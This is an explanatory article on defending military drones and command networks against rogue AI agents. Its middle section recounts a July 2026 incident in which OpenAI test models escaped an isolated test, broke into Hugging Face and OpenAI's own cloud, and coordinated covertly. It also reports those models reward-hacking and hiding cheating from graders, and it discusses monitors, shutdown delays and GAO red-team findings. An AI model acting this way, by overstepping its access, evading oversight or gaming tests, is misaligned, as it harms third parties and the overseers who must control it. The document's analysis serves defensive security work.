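# Cybersecurity of military drones and command systems against rogue AI agents

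## How military drones are controlled, and whom their security was built to stop

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. People fly it remotely, software flies it, or the two share the work. Some drones carry weapons. All of them depend on a larger command and control (C2) system, which consists of the people, networks and software that commanders use to see the battlefield and give orders. Cybersecurity for these systems means keeping out anyone trying to spy on them, disable them or take them over.

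Until recently, planners of military drone security assumed that attackers would be human, whether a foreign spy service, a criminal gang or a clever amateur. They built defences around what such people can afford, how fast they work and what they fear. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using a computer much as a person would. Some have now broken into systems without anyone ordering them to, as in the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI's test models and the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Whether defences planned against people would hold against such an agent depends on what the planners assumed about attackers.

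### One order, out and back

Suppose a brigade commander wants to know what vehicles are beside a bridge, and may want them destroyed. A staff officer logs in to the command network and enters the request. Logging in requires a credential, which is proof of the right to enter, such as a password, a smart card or a cryptographic key. Authentication is the check that a command or user is what it claims to be. The same network carries maps, the positions of friendly units and lists of targets, so an intruder there can learn a good deal without accessing a drone.

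The request reaches the crew at the ground control station, which may be a laptop in a trench or a building on another continent. A National Academies Press glossary describes the fixed military kind as a control centre in a building that operates one or more drones, mainly over a satellite link. The crew draw a route on a map display. According to *The Command and Control Element*, a page from a Penn State course on unmanned aircraft, the station's computers connect the operator to the aircraft, manage the data link and handle navigation, while a ground terminal sends and receives signals. Other displays show the state of the aircraft and what its sensors pick up. Much of this is ordinary computing equipment and has the same flaws as other computers.

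The ground terminal sends commands by radio, directly to the aircraft if it is within line of sight and by satellite if it is not. People often confuse the two protections that matter on this link, encryption and authentication. Encryption scrambles a message so that only a holder of the right key can read it. Authentication lets the aircraft's computer reject commands that did not come from its own station. A link can have one without the other. For example, a drone may accept commands only from its crew but broadcast video that anyone who receives the signal can watch. Encryption also protects a message only in transit, because a computer has to decrypt data before processing it. A Defense Science Board task force of outside experts warned the US Secretary of Defense in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that advanced attackers target data when it is decrypted.

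The autopilot on board turns commands into movements of the engine and control surfaces. It can also fly a whole mission from instructions the crew loaded beforehand. If commands stop arriving, the drone switches to its lost-link behaviour, a routine its makers or crew have programmed, such as circling, flying home or landing. The autopilot gets its position from the navigation system, which usually combines satellite signals with data from motion sensors in the aircraft. If that position is wrong, the drone will fly to the wrong place even when the autopilot is working properly.

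When the aircraft is over the bridge, its camera sends pictures back over the data link. The crew study them and report over the command network to the commander, who decides whether to strike. To carry out a strike, the crew send a release command and the aircraft's electronics release the weapon. An autonomous weapon system can work without that command because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Weapons are also the main difference between military and civil drones. Penn State's *Lesson 2* lists an aircraft, people, a payload, control elements and a data link as the parts of most systems, and adds a weapon platform and supporting soldiers for the military version.

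The crew's report then appears as a mark on a map that other units use. False data sent up this path can do as much harm as false commands sent down it. The Defense Science Board listed crashed drones, misdirected operations and commanders who no longer trust anything on their screens among the possible consequences of an attack.

After the drone lands, technicians connect maintenance computers to it, load new software, maps and cryptographic keys, and replace parts. The manufacturer wrote some of that software and bought the rest, along with most of the chips, from other companies. A drone that flies for a few hours may be exposed to this maintenance and update chain for weeks.

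### Three routes to a weapon

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Makers repair the vulnerabilities they know about, but a "zero-day" has no repair because the maker has not yet learned of it. Nobody expects to find every vulnerability. The Defense Science Board estimated that it would take years to fully test a commercial operating system, with nearly 50 million lines of code, or a complex chip, with over two billion transistors. Armed forces therefore use red teams, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In the Board's view, however, no test will ever prove a system secure.

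An outside attacker starts with no access to a weapon and can get in through a network, a radio link or a careless user. The simplest defence is an air gap, which keeps a system disconnected from less trusted networks, but it does not stop every intrusion. In 2008, malicious software spread into classified US networks after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military computer.

Attacks through corrupted updates or suppliers differ in that the owners install the harmful code or hardware themselves. The Defense Science Board's main example dates from 1976 to 1984, when sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad contained a Soviet device that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The device was built into a part that looked unaltered, and the Americans learned of it only through a tip from a friendly intelligence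 service. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers, working six days a week with X-ray equipment, needed months to recover the machines and find the device, and a modern processor has far more places to hide one than a typewriter does.

The remaining route requires no break-in, because the armed forces give an AI system access so that it can sort intelligence, write code, plan missions or fly drones. If the system then pursues goals that nobody approved, it does so from inside and with valid credentials. The closest threat in the Board's study is the "traitorous insider", a person with human motives. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to allow for "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", wording that fits an intruder better than software the owner chose to install.

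AI can play a part in any of these routes, and it matters who is behind it. In a human-directed AI attack, people choose the target and AI does much of the work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected such a campaign in September 2025, in which a group probably working for the Chinese state used AI agents for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work of spying on about thirty targets. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on computer networks in pursuit of goals that no responsible person authorised. It need not be hostile, and may be carrying out an assigned task by methods that nobody approved.

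An attack directed by people and one carried out by a rogue AI agent can look the same in a defender's logs for quite some time. The difference matters when the defender wants the attack to stop. People directing an attack can be threatened, arrested or bargained with, and they can usually call it off. A rogue agent may have a company that built it or a customer who started it, but neither may be able to stop it. A human-directed attack can also become a rogue one partway through, if the people directing it lose control of the AI they are using.

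### How the Pentagon ranks attackers

Because no system can stop every attack, designers work from a threat model, which specifies the attackers a system is built to withstand, including their means and aims. The Defense Science Board's threat model has six tiers and is based on more than fifty briefings to its 24 task-force members, the last in August 2012.

| Tier | The attacker | What the attacker can do |
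|---|---|---|
| I | Amateurs using malicious code that others wrote | Exploit known vulnerabilities |
| II | More experienced people who write their own tools | Exploit known vulnerabilities in pursuit of a definite aim, such as stealing financial data |
| III | Skilled practitioners, often selling what they steal to criminals | Find and use unknown vulnerabilities |
| IV | Large, organised, well-funded criminal or state teams | Find unknown vulnerabilities and build tools for them as a professional operation |
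| V | States | Create vulnerabilities by tampering with products in design, manufacture or supply |
| VI | States using all their military and intelligence means | Combine cyber operations with spies, bribery and physical access, many operations at a time |

Attackers higher on this scale have more skill, money and organisation. The Board drew the scale as a pyramid, which narrows towards the top because there are fewer attackers there, and gave each tier a nominal cost of entry. It saw a "vast number" of parties at the bottom and a handful of countries at the top, naming the United States, China and Russia. Attackers in the top tier spend billions of dollars and years of work.

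The Board also recommended different measures for different tiers of attacker. Good defences, properly run, can stop attackers in Tiers I and II. For Tiers III and IV, the Board also wanted ways to limit the damage from successful attacks. It held that nobody could defend against Tiers V and VI with confidence, so it proposed deterrence, with nuclear retaliation as the last resort. To make the threat of a response believable, it proposed isolating a small part of the conventional force, such as twenty aircraft from a fleet of hundreds, so that this part would still work after the worst attack.

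A simpler scale came into use for buying weapons. Davidson, Pitcher and Correia, in *New DoD Approach on the Cyber Survivability of Weapon Systems*, presented four tiers of attacker that the Pentagon had declassified for the purpose. A "nascent" attacker has little or no organised capability. A "limited" one uses public tools against easily reached, unencrypted networks. A "moderate" one writes custom malicious software and can break into more isolated networks. An "advanced" one runs long, complex operations that combine several branches of intelligence. The Pentagon has since moved to five tiers. Those responsible for a new weapon choose the most capable attacker it must withstand, which helps determine how much protection they pay for. In Davidson and colleagues' notional example of a drone, the choice of tier starts from the expected enemy, in this case insurgents and irregular forces.

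This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it ties the level of protection to a particular enemy in a particular theatre, and a rogue AI agent belongs to neither. A drone bought for use against insurgents still has a ground station, a supplier and a maintenance network, and an agent loose on networks could come across any of these even if its goals had nothing to do with the war.

Judged by skill alone, an AI agent is fairly easy to place among the Board's six tiers. Attackers in Tiers I and II use published tools, while those in Tiers III and IV find previously unknown vulnerabilities, which AI systems now do in widely used software. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in the size and organisation of the team. That distinction fits AI agents less well, because an agent can run in many copies without recruiting, training or paying anyone, though the copies may not coordinate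 as well as a professional team. The Board also gives the amount an attacker must invest to reach each tier, but this is a poor guide to a rogue agent, whose developer has already made the investment for another purpose.

The top of the scale fits AI agents poorly. Tier VI involves spies, blackmail and physical access to equipment, none of which an agent has unless people act for it. Tier V covers tampering with hardware, which requires physical access to a factory or shipment, and tampering with software, which may not. The Board noted that outside parties, including open-source projects, write and maintain many of the components in modern systems.

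The Board recognised that some attackers "will not be deterred", naming terrorist organisations and lone wolves, and it placed them in the low and middle tiers, where the remedy is defence. A rogue AI agent with Tier III or IV skill could go there too. The scheme has no place for a more skilled agent, because above Tier IV it includes only governments as attackers and relies on deterrence alone.

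### Five assumptions about the attacker

Behind the tiers, and behind the defences of the same period, lie five assumptions:

1. Skilled attackers are few.
2. They work at human pace.
3. Someone behind them can be identified and deterred.
4. They start outside.
5. A credential stands for a known person.

The Defense Science Board explicitly stated that skilled attackers are scarce and that they can be identified and deterred, though it is an advisory committee and does not necessarily speak for the Pentagon. The other three assumptions are inferences from how the Pentagon built and staffed its defences, so they deserve somewhat less confidence.

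The Board wrote in its summary that deterrence will stay viable "only because" attackers at the top two tiers are "limited to a few state actors who have much to hold at risk", and because the United States can be confident of tracing an attack that threatens its existence. At the lower tiers, the Board thought attackers were plentiful and defences poor. Small red teams using tools from the internet disrupted military exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to start again without the cyberattack. Rogue AI agents may therefore change little for badly defended systems, since amateurs' tools were already enough to disrupt them. Well-defended systems have more to lose, because their safety depends on few people being able to get in.

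The Board conceded that tracing an isolated attack "can be slow and difficult". It was more hopeful about attacks large enough to harm the whole country, reasoning that these take planning and several lines of approach, which usually leave clues. Such clues might also lead to a rogue AI agent and the company whose computers it ran on. But deterrence also requires a threat to something the attacker values, and it has to work before the attack. Laws and penalties can make a company more careful, though they cannot dissuade it from an attack it never decided to make. A victim could also mistake a rogue agent for a state's weapon and retaliate against a government that gave no order.

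Military networks were staffed as if attackers worked at human pace, although no official in these documents wrote that they did. The Board even warned that cyber actions can take place in very short periods. Much of the networks' upkeep consisted of "manual tasks performed by overworked network technicians and administrators", and investigators often found that an intruder had been inside a system for a year or more before anyone noticed. The Board recommended automating repairs and freeing people to hunt for intruders. Fast attacks had already occurred by then. In January 2003, a self-spreading program called Slammer knocked out monitoring computers at the idle Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, although it was not aimed at the plant. Slammer spread faster than people could react, but it could only repeat itself. An AI agent can change its approach when something blocks it, which in 2013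 only people did, and they did it at human speed.

The Pentagon seems to have assumed that attackers start outside its network, because it put filters between its unclassified network and the internet, and sensors at the points where the two meet. By 2013 the Board considered the boundary defences "only marginally effective". It asked for monitoring behind the firewalls and counted insiders among the threats. Since 2022 the Pentagon has been moving towards "zero trust", an approach in which a network repeatedly checks every user and device, wherever they are. Officials have done more to abandon this assumption than any of the other four, though equipment too old to update still relies on defences around it. The Board advised isolating such equipment and presuming that an attacker had already got in.

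The last assumption is built into the Common Access Card, the smart card Pentagon staff use to log in, which the Board described as part of the department's "strong authentication". Each card belongs to one person. The assumption was never strictly true, because software has long had its own accounts, but those programs did narrow, fixed jobs and an administrator was responsible for each. An AI agent with its own account, or working inside an officer's session, can do many things its administrator did not foresee. When it sends a command, the authentication check correctly passes because the credential is genuine and has not been stolen. The check cannot establish whether a person decided to send the command.

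## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test models

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its AI models could break into computers. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out that month. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion that followed to the prototype.

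OpenAI ran the test with several safeguards off. Its commercial models refuse many requests to attack computers, and separate programs called classifiers block dangerous activity that the models do not refuse. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the refusals and left out the classifiers to find out the most the models could do. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary customer's agent behaves. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack the systems around them during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But a military unit that develops offensive cyber tools has little use for a model that refuses to attack, so its set-up would probably look more like OpenAI's test than like ChatGPT.

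The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the isolation failed. Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI described the models as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". People had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, which makes them rogue AI agents even though everything they did served their assigned task.

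### When it began, and when it stopped

Published accounts give different dates, partly because they date different events. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July. Hugging Face's record of their actions starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, but the agents spent the first two days on other companies' services. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which treats this period as a separate first stage. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

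Neither company states when the intrusion was contained, but the best estimate is Monday 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". The last action in Hugging Face's record came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and OpenAI also dates the end of the compromise to that day. A passage of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in Tildes' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* says the agents were inside for "roughly two and a half days", which is consistent with the just under 58 hours between the first extraction of data and the last recorded action. The date remains an inference, because Hugging Face rebuilt much of its record from logs on an outside server the agents had used, and the last entry may only show when the company obtained those logs.

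OpenAI recognised its own models on 20 July. The date often given, 21 July, is when it told the public.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the companies knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from OpenAI's research environment | An OpenAI team noticed |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
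| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI found that someone had taken over the service, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and used outside services | Neither company had noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent |
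| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | The two companies connected their investigations |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

### What the defenders were up against

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, contains 17,613 actions recorded over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. A team of people could keep up that rate for an afternoon, but hardly for four days and nights. Activity peaked sharply on 11 July. Most of the actions failed. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quoted Hugging Face's view that AI agents increase the number of routes an attacker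 can try and the speed at which it can replace the ones that fail. Failed attempts use up a human attacker's time and patience, and sometimes their nerve, but they hindered these agents very little.

The agents also coordinated the attack through a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of that non-profit evaluator and a contractor for the research group Redwood Research, examined this coordination. According to OpenAI, the agents built the board out of an internal service meant for something else. They gradually developed rules for addressing messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts between their actions. Agents in separate runs of the test used one another's findings. The agents developed this organisation without anyone setting it up, and organisation of this kind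 is most of what separates a professional hacking team from a crowd of skilled individuals in the Defense Science Board's tiers.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion fairly fast, in about two days over a weekend. In the military networks that the Board described in 2013, intruders often went unseen for a year or more. An AI system that sorts security alerts raised the alarm by connecting several that might have looked minor separately, but too late to stop the agents from getting what they were after. According to OpenAI's chronology, they downloaded a private dataset of test material on the afternoon of 12 July, some 37 hours after they first got data out of Hugging Face and most of a day before the last recorded action. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its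 response.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Five and a half hours is a respectable response time for people who have to work out what an alert means. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator-level control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent also solved its assigned problem in the way OpenAI had intended.

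OpenAI had received warnings well before that. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) singled out the timeline as the interesting part of the company's report. The alert on 27 June worked as designed, and staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. They may have taken the strange network activity as a sign that the hacking test was going well. Armed forces regularly run exercises and red-team tests, so their staff could explain an odd alert the same way.

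### Eleven days without a name

From the first recorded action on 9 July to the match on 20 July, nobody knew who was behind the attack. For most of that time OpenAI did not know there was anything to look for, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, noted that its employees were unaware for several days of what the models were doing. On 16 July Hugging Face could say that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered it or who had started it. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one without any, but not a developer's own internal test.

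OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems. Once the companies began comparing evidence, they matched the intrusion to OpenAI's agents in less than a day. Before that, each held part of the evidence and had no particular reason to share it with the other.

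Asking who would want what the attacker took, as investigators usually do to narrow down suspects, would have helped little here. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, said that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the command. Forlini quotes his conclusion that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

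The volume of the agents' activity brought down a service inside OpenAI on 4 July, and there is no sign that any of them meant to disable it. A commander whose map stops updating during a battle has the same problem whether an enemy planned the failure or an agent caused it while looking for something else, but the possible responses differ. Deterrence could not have worked in July, because the agents were not weighing the risk of punishment and OpenAI had not chosen to attack anyone. Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law, but a prosecution would have come too late to stop this attack.

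### Stopping the models

After OpenAI knew which models were responsible, it still took several days to shut them all down, even though it had developed them, was running them on its own computers, and had full authority and every reason to hurry. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked the test from running. By 23 July staff reported that every job using the prototype's family of models had stopped. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. Staff later found another, lightly used version and shut it down on 29 July.

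OpenAI's plan of action included clear rules for when to raise an alarm about a model's behaviour and who may pause or end a test. The company also promised tighter limits on network access across its research systems and regular automated security testing. It said it would test models for unauthorised and deceptive behaviour throughout their development, including models that only its own staff use.

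Clear triggers matter because almost all the delay that summer occurred while people were deciding whether they had a problem. Stopping a model does not by itself remove accounts or programs that agents have already left on other people's machines. Hugging Face, the first organisation to recognise an attack in July, could not have asked for a halt because it did not know whose model to stop.

### When people direct the AI

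The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is a useful comparison because AI did most of the work but people were in charge. According to its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and decided at a few points in each operation whether to continue. The attacks succeeded in only a small number of cases.

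The spies wanted secrets that a government would value, so a victim could guess what kind of culprit was responsible, and its government could protest, impose sanctions or retaliate. The operators could also have called off the campaign whenever they stepped in. Nobody had that chance with the July agents, because no person was following what they did outside the test.

Anthropic cut off the spies' access to Claude by banning the accounts involved. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion into its systems, and about six days later OpenAI began shutting down the tests that the intrusion had come from. Anthropic and OpenAI could take these steps because the models ran on computers they controlled. No company has that control over a model that anyone can download and run.

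OpenAI expects people to copy what its agents did by accident. In its technical report, it advised organisations to prepare for attackers who deliberately use groups of cooperating agents, which it called "a credible near-term threat". It also wrote that organisations "should no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations require continuous human direction". OpenAI was addressing businesses, but its statement contradicts the idea of a skilled attacker on which the Pentagon based its tiers.

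### Two forecasts

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar had described attackers of this kind in a 2025 paper, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They argued that autonomous cyberweapons are technically feasible, and that rivalry between states and the nature of cyberspace make them a credible route to catastrophe. Their proposed remedies include political agreements, AI for defence and "analogue resilience", which means keeping ways to run essential services without vulnerable digital systems.

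*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave the broader class of such agents its name, usually shortened to HACCA. A HACCA can run a multi-stage cyber campaign by itself, at a level that rivals leading criminal groups or state-backed hackers. The report considers several dangers, including losing control of a HACCA.

The July agents partly fit that description. They planned and carried out a multi-stage campaign, found previously unknown vulnerabilities, and got what they were looking for. But they did not support themselves. They ran on OpenAI's hardware at OpenAI's expense, so OpenAI could shut them down. An agent that could find its own computing power and keep copies of itself running would be much harder to stop, but the published accounts of the incident do not show one doing so. Dubber and Lazar were concerned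 with weapons that states build on purpose. Avoiding such weapons would not remove the danger, because the July attack was unauthorised and arose from a company's attempt to measure a risk, with no arms race or military order involved.

### Are such agents too clumsy to matter?

A sceptic could argue from these accounts that an agent is a brittle attacker that succeeds only where someone has left a system exposed and the safeguards off. Most of the 17,613 actions achieved nothing. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. OpenAI calls the July intrusion "an outlier scenario" that needed an unusual combination of circumstances: some tasks in the test were impossible, the models kept at them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them further from their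 assignment.

The agents' failures are weaker evidence of their limits than the same failures would be for people. A human team that failed as often would run out of money or get caught, but the agents tried something else and needed only one route to work. The unusual circumstances are also limited reassurance, because tasks that cannot be done as instructed are common in ordinary work. Armed forces face them constantly, since links fail and files go missing. OpenAI attributed the agents' behavior partly to training, in which models had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools did not work. Such behavior can appear wherever tasks are hard. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI was still updating in September, says the company first understood the incident mainly as a security matter but later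 came to see it as models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

The sceptic's other objection, and the stronger of the two, is that such agents are noisy, because they take thousands of actions that leave traces. Both companies' monitoring did detect the agents. OpenAI also ran its automated review system over some of the July records afterwards and found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions if it had been switched on. This suggests that monitoring OpenAI already had would have helped a good deal.

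A defender may still fail to understand the noise in time. OpenAI's staff saw signs in May, June and early July and misjudged them each time. Hugging Face needed AI to make sense of the records, but the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what it said would usually take days. A Western military in the same position would want a model it had approved beforehand.

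The evidence is mixed on how far the agents meant to hide. OpenAI found that the models tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but it saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Hugging Face wrote that it had to separate genuine damage from "decoy activity". The agents also encrypted some of their code, most of which Hugging Face deciphered. If they mostly did not mean to hide, a more careful agent might take longer to detect than the two days these took.

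### From a commercial cloud to a military network

Physical differences make a military command network harder to attack in this way than Hugging Face. Hugging Face exists to accept files from strangers, and the agents got in through the systems that process those files. A command network does not have that purpose, and many military networks have no direct connection to the internet. The agents' models also ran on OpenAI's computers, so the attack depended on a working link between those computers and the target. An outside agent of this kind could not send instructions to a fully isolated network or receive results from it. That protection weakens once the armed forces install AI models on the isolated network.

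A lack of motive also offers military systems some protection. The agents went to Hugging Face because they had reason to think it held their answers, and they would have had no such reason to go to a drone squadron's ground station. An agent with a different task might, for example if it were checking a supplier's software or looking for satellite images.

AI models are less familiar with drones and radios than with cloud services, which run on widely used software with public documentation. But OpenAI pointed out that its models had found new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Military ground stations, maintenance laptops, planning offices and contractors also use many of the same commercial products as everyone else. The agents also used genuine credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and a contractor's employee can make the same mistake as a Hugging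 Face user.

Recovery would be harder for armed forces. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials within days, while its public services kept running. OpenAI took a compromised service offline and replaced it overnight. Armed forces cannot do that with an aircraft in flight. Replacing keys and software across a drone fleet requires physical work at every base that has the drones, possibly while the commander needs them for an operation.

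An intrusion into a military network would differ most in who had to share information. On 20 July two companies on good terms exchanged credentials, addresses and account names, and identified the culprit the same day. A defence ministry that found an unknown agent in its command network would have to ask a foreign company or a rival government for such details, and reveal what it had lost in doing so. Schneier thought that if the model had been Chinese, made by a Chinese company, the result would have been "an international crisis". Hugging Face treated the intrusion as a matter for forensic specialists and the police during the eleven days when the culprit was unknown, but a government under attack might spend that time deciding whom to retaliate against.

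## The Pentagon's own attacks on its weapon systems

A real intrusion showed OpenAI and Hugging Face how well their defences worked. The Pentagon tries to find out in advance by having red teams attack its own weapons. Most of the results are secret, but *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) summarises several years of them. The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, and the Senate Armed Services Committee requested it. It dealt mainly with weapons still in development, on which the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion.

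GAO's auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017. They also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the offices in charge of nine major weapon programmes. Their main finding was that nearly every major weapon that went through operational testing in those years had a flaw an attacker could use to stop it from doing its job. Operational tests come late in development and help officials decide whether a weapon is ready for use.

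### Two people and one hour

In one test, a team of two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see in real time what the operators saw. A third made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

The teams needed only basic tools, in the lower three of the four tiers that the Pentagon then used to rank attackers. Several used free software or information from the internet. Some weapons still had the default passwords of their commercial software, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such timings mean little, because a determined attacker can spend months or years on a system, so a password that takes a few days to crack is no better than one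 that takes a few hours. An AI agent can also keep attacking a system for as long as someone pays for the computers.

In some tests, parts of a system shut down when the team merely scanned it to see what was there, a basic step in an attack. One team had to stop for safety reasons after a scan. A rogue AI agent could therefore disable a weapon it wasn't targeting just by looking around, as the July agents did to a service inside OpenAI.

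Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and "near-siders", the Pentagon's word for people without authorisation who can physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a ship. This is only partly comforting, because an AI model that the armed forces install on a system starts out as an insider.

The tests also count against the argument that AI agents are too noisy to go unnoticed. Noise reveals an agent only to defenders who are watching and know how their system normally behaves. One test team was deliberately noisy and the operators still missed it, and another worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. In one weapon the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a team rebooted a system to disable it, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained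 crashes were normal. Several systems recorded the intruders' activity in logs that nobody read.

### Flaws that people already knew about

According to one test report, the weapon's managers had fixed only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control. The managers told GAO that they had worked out a solution but that for some reason nobody had put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier testers had already reported.

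Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, but test teams had routinely defeated such controls when they were badly set up. Officials whose weapons had been tested sometimes questioned the results, arguing that the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would have.

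The test organisations and the NSA rejected that complaint. They said that real attackers do not have a tester's deadline or budget, and that the extra information partly makes up for this difference. The officials' complaint has some merit for an outside AI agent, which would begin without the design documents. But time and money limit an agent even less than they limit a foreign spy service, so the NSA's answer applies even more strongly to an agent.

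GAO's evidence has limits. The auditors did not name the weapons or include details that might identify them. Each example comes from a single system, and the makers may have fixed the flaw before the weapon reached troops. The nine programme offices were not a representative sample, so their officials' confidence may not be typical.

The tests were also milder than a real attack, which suggests that the weapons were more vulnerable than the results showed. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every flaw. They generally did not test industrial control equipment, such as the computers that run a ship's engines, and they did not look for counterfeit parts. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the team had no permission to attack. GAO concluded that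 the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a small fraction of the total.

### The record since 2018

GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (March 2021), found that programmes had better access to experts, and that those the auditors examined had done or planned more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier ones. But three of the five programmes whose contracts GAO reviewed had awarded them with no cybersecurity requirements, even though Pentagon guidance warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". Only the Air Force had issued service-wide guidance on writing such requirements. GAO recommended that the other services do the same, and the Army published its guidance in March 2022. Navy officials said in May 2026 that they expected to finish theirs, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028.

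Weapons take so long to build that improvements reach the troops slowly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), a review of 106 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, found that major ones were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, and a year later the average was over 12 years. On that schedule, a weapon that enters service in 2026 was begun in about 2014, roughly when the Pentagon started to take the cybersecurity of weapons seriously.

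GAO's later *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes were completing their cybersecurity assessments before the decisions those assessments should inform. Among faster-track programmes, which aim to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, 4 of 19 had done or planned the recommended assessments in time, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. More programmes than before had adopted zero trust, but most still had no strategy for it. Some managers explained this by saying that their weapon had no network connection. GAO's 2018 study gives reason to doubt that explanation, because officials at the time often overlooked radio receivers and other ways in.

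The Air Force is fitting the B-52 bomber with new engines and a new radar, and intends to fly it through the 2050s. Both upgrade programmes plan to run two key cybersecurity tests after production has started, when, according to GAO, there is less time and money to fix the problems testers find.

GAO's auditors mostly check whether tests take place. The main public source of test results is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing of major weapons and had 173 systems on its oversight list at the end of September 2025. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would meet in combat. Six could, two could in part and four could not. The failures were mainly due to weaknesses against cyberattack.

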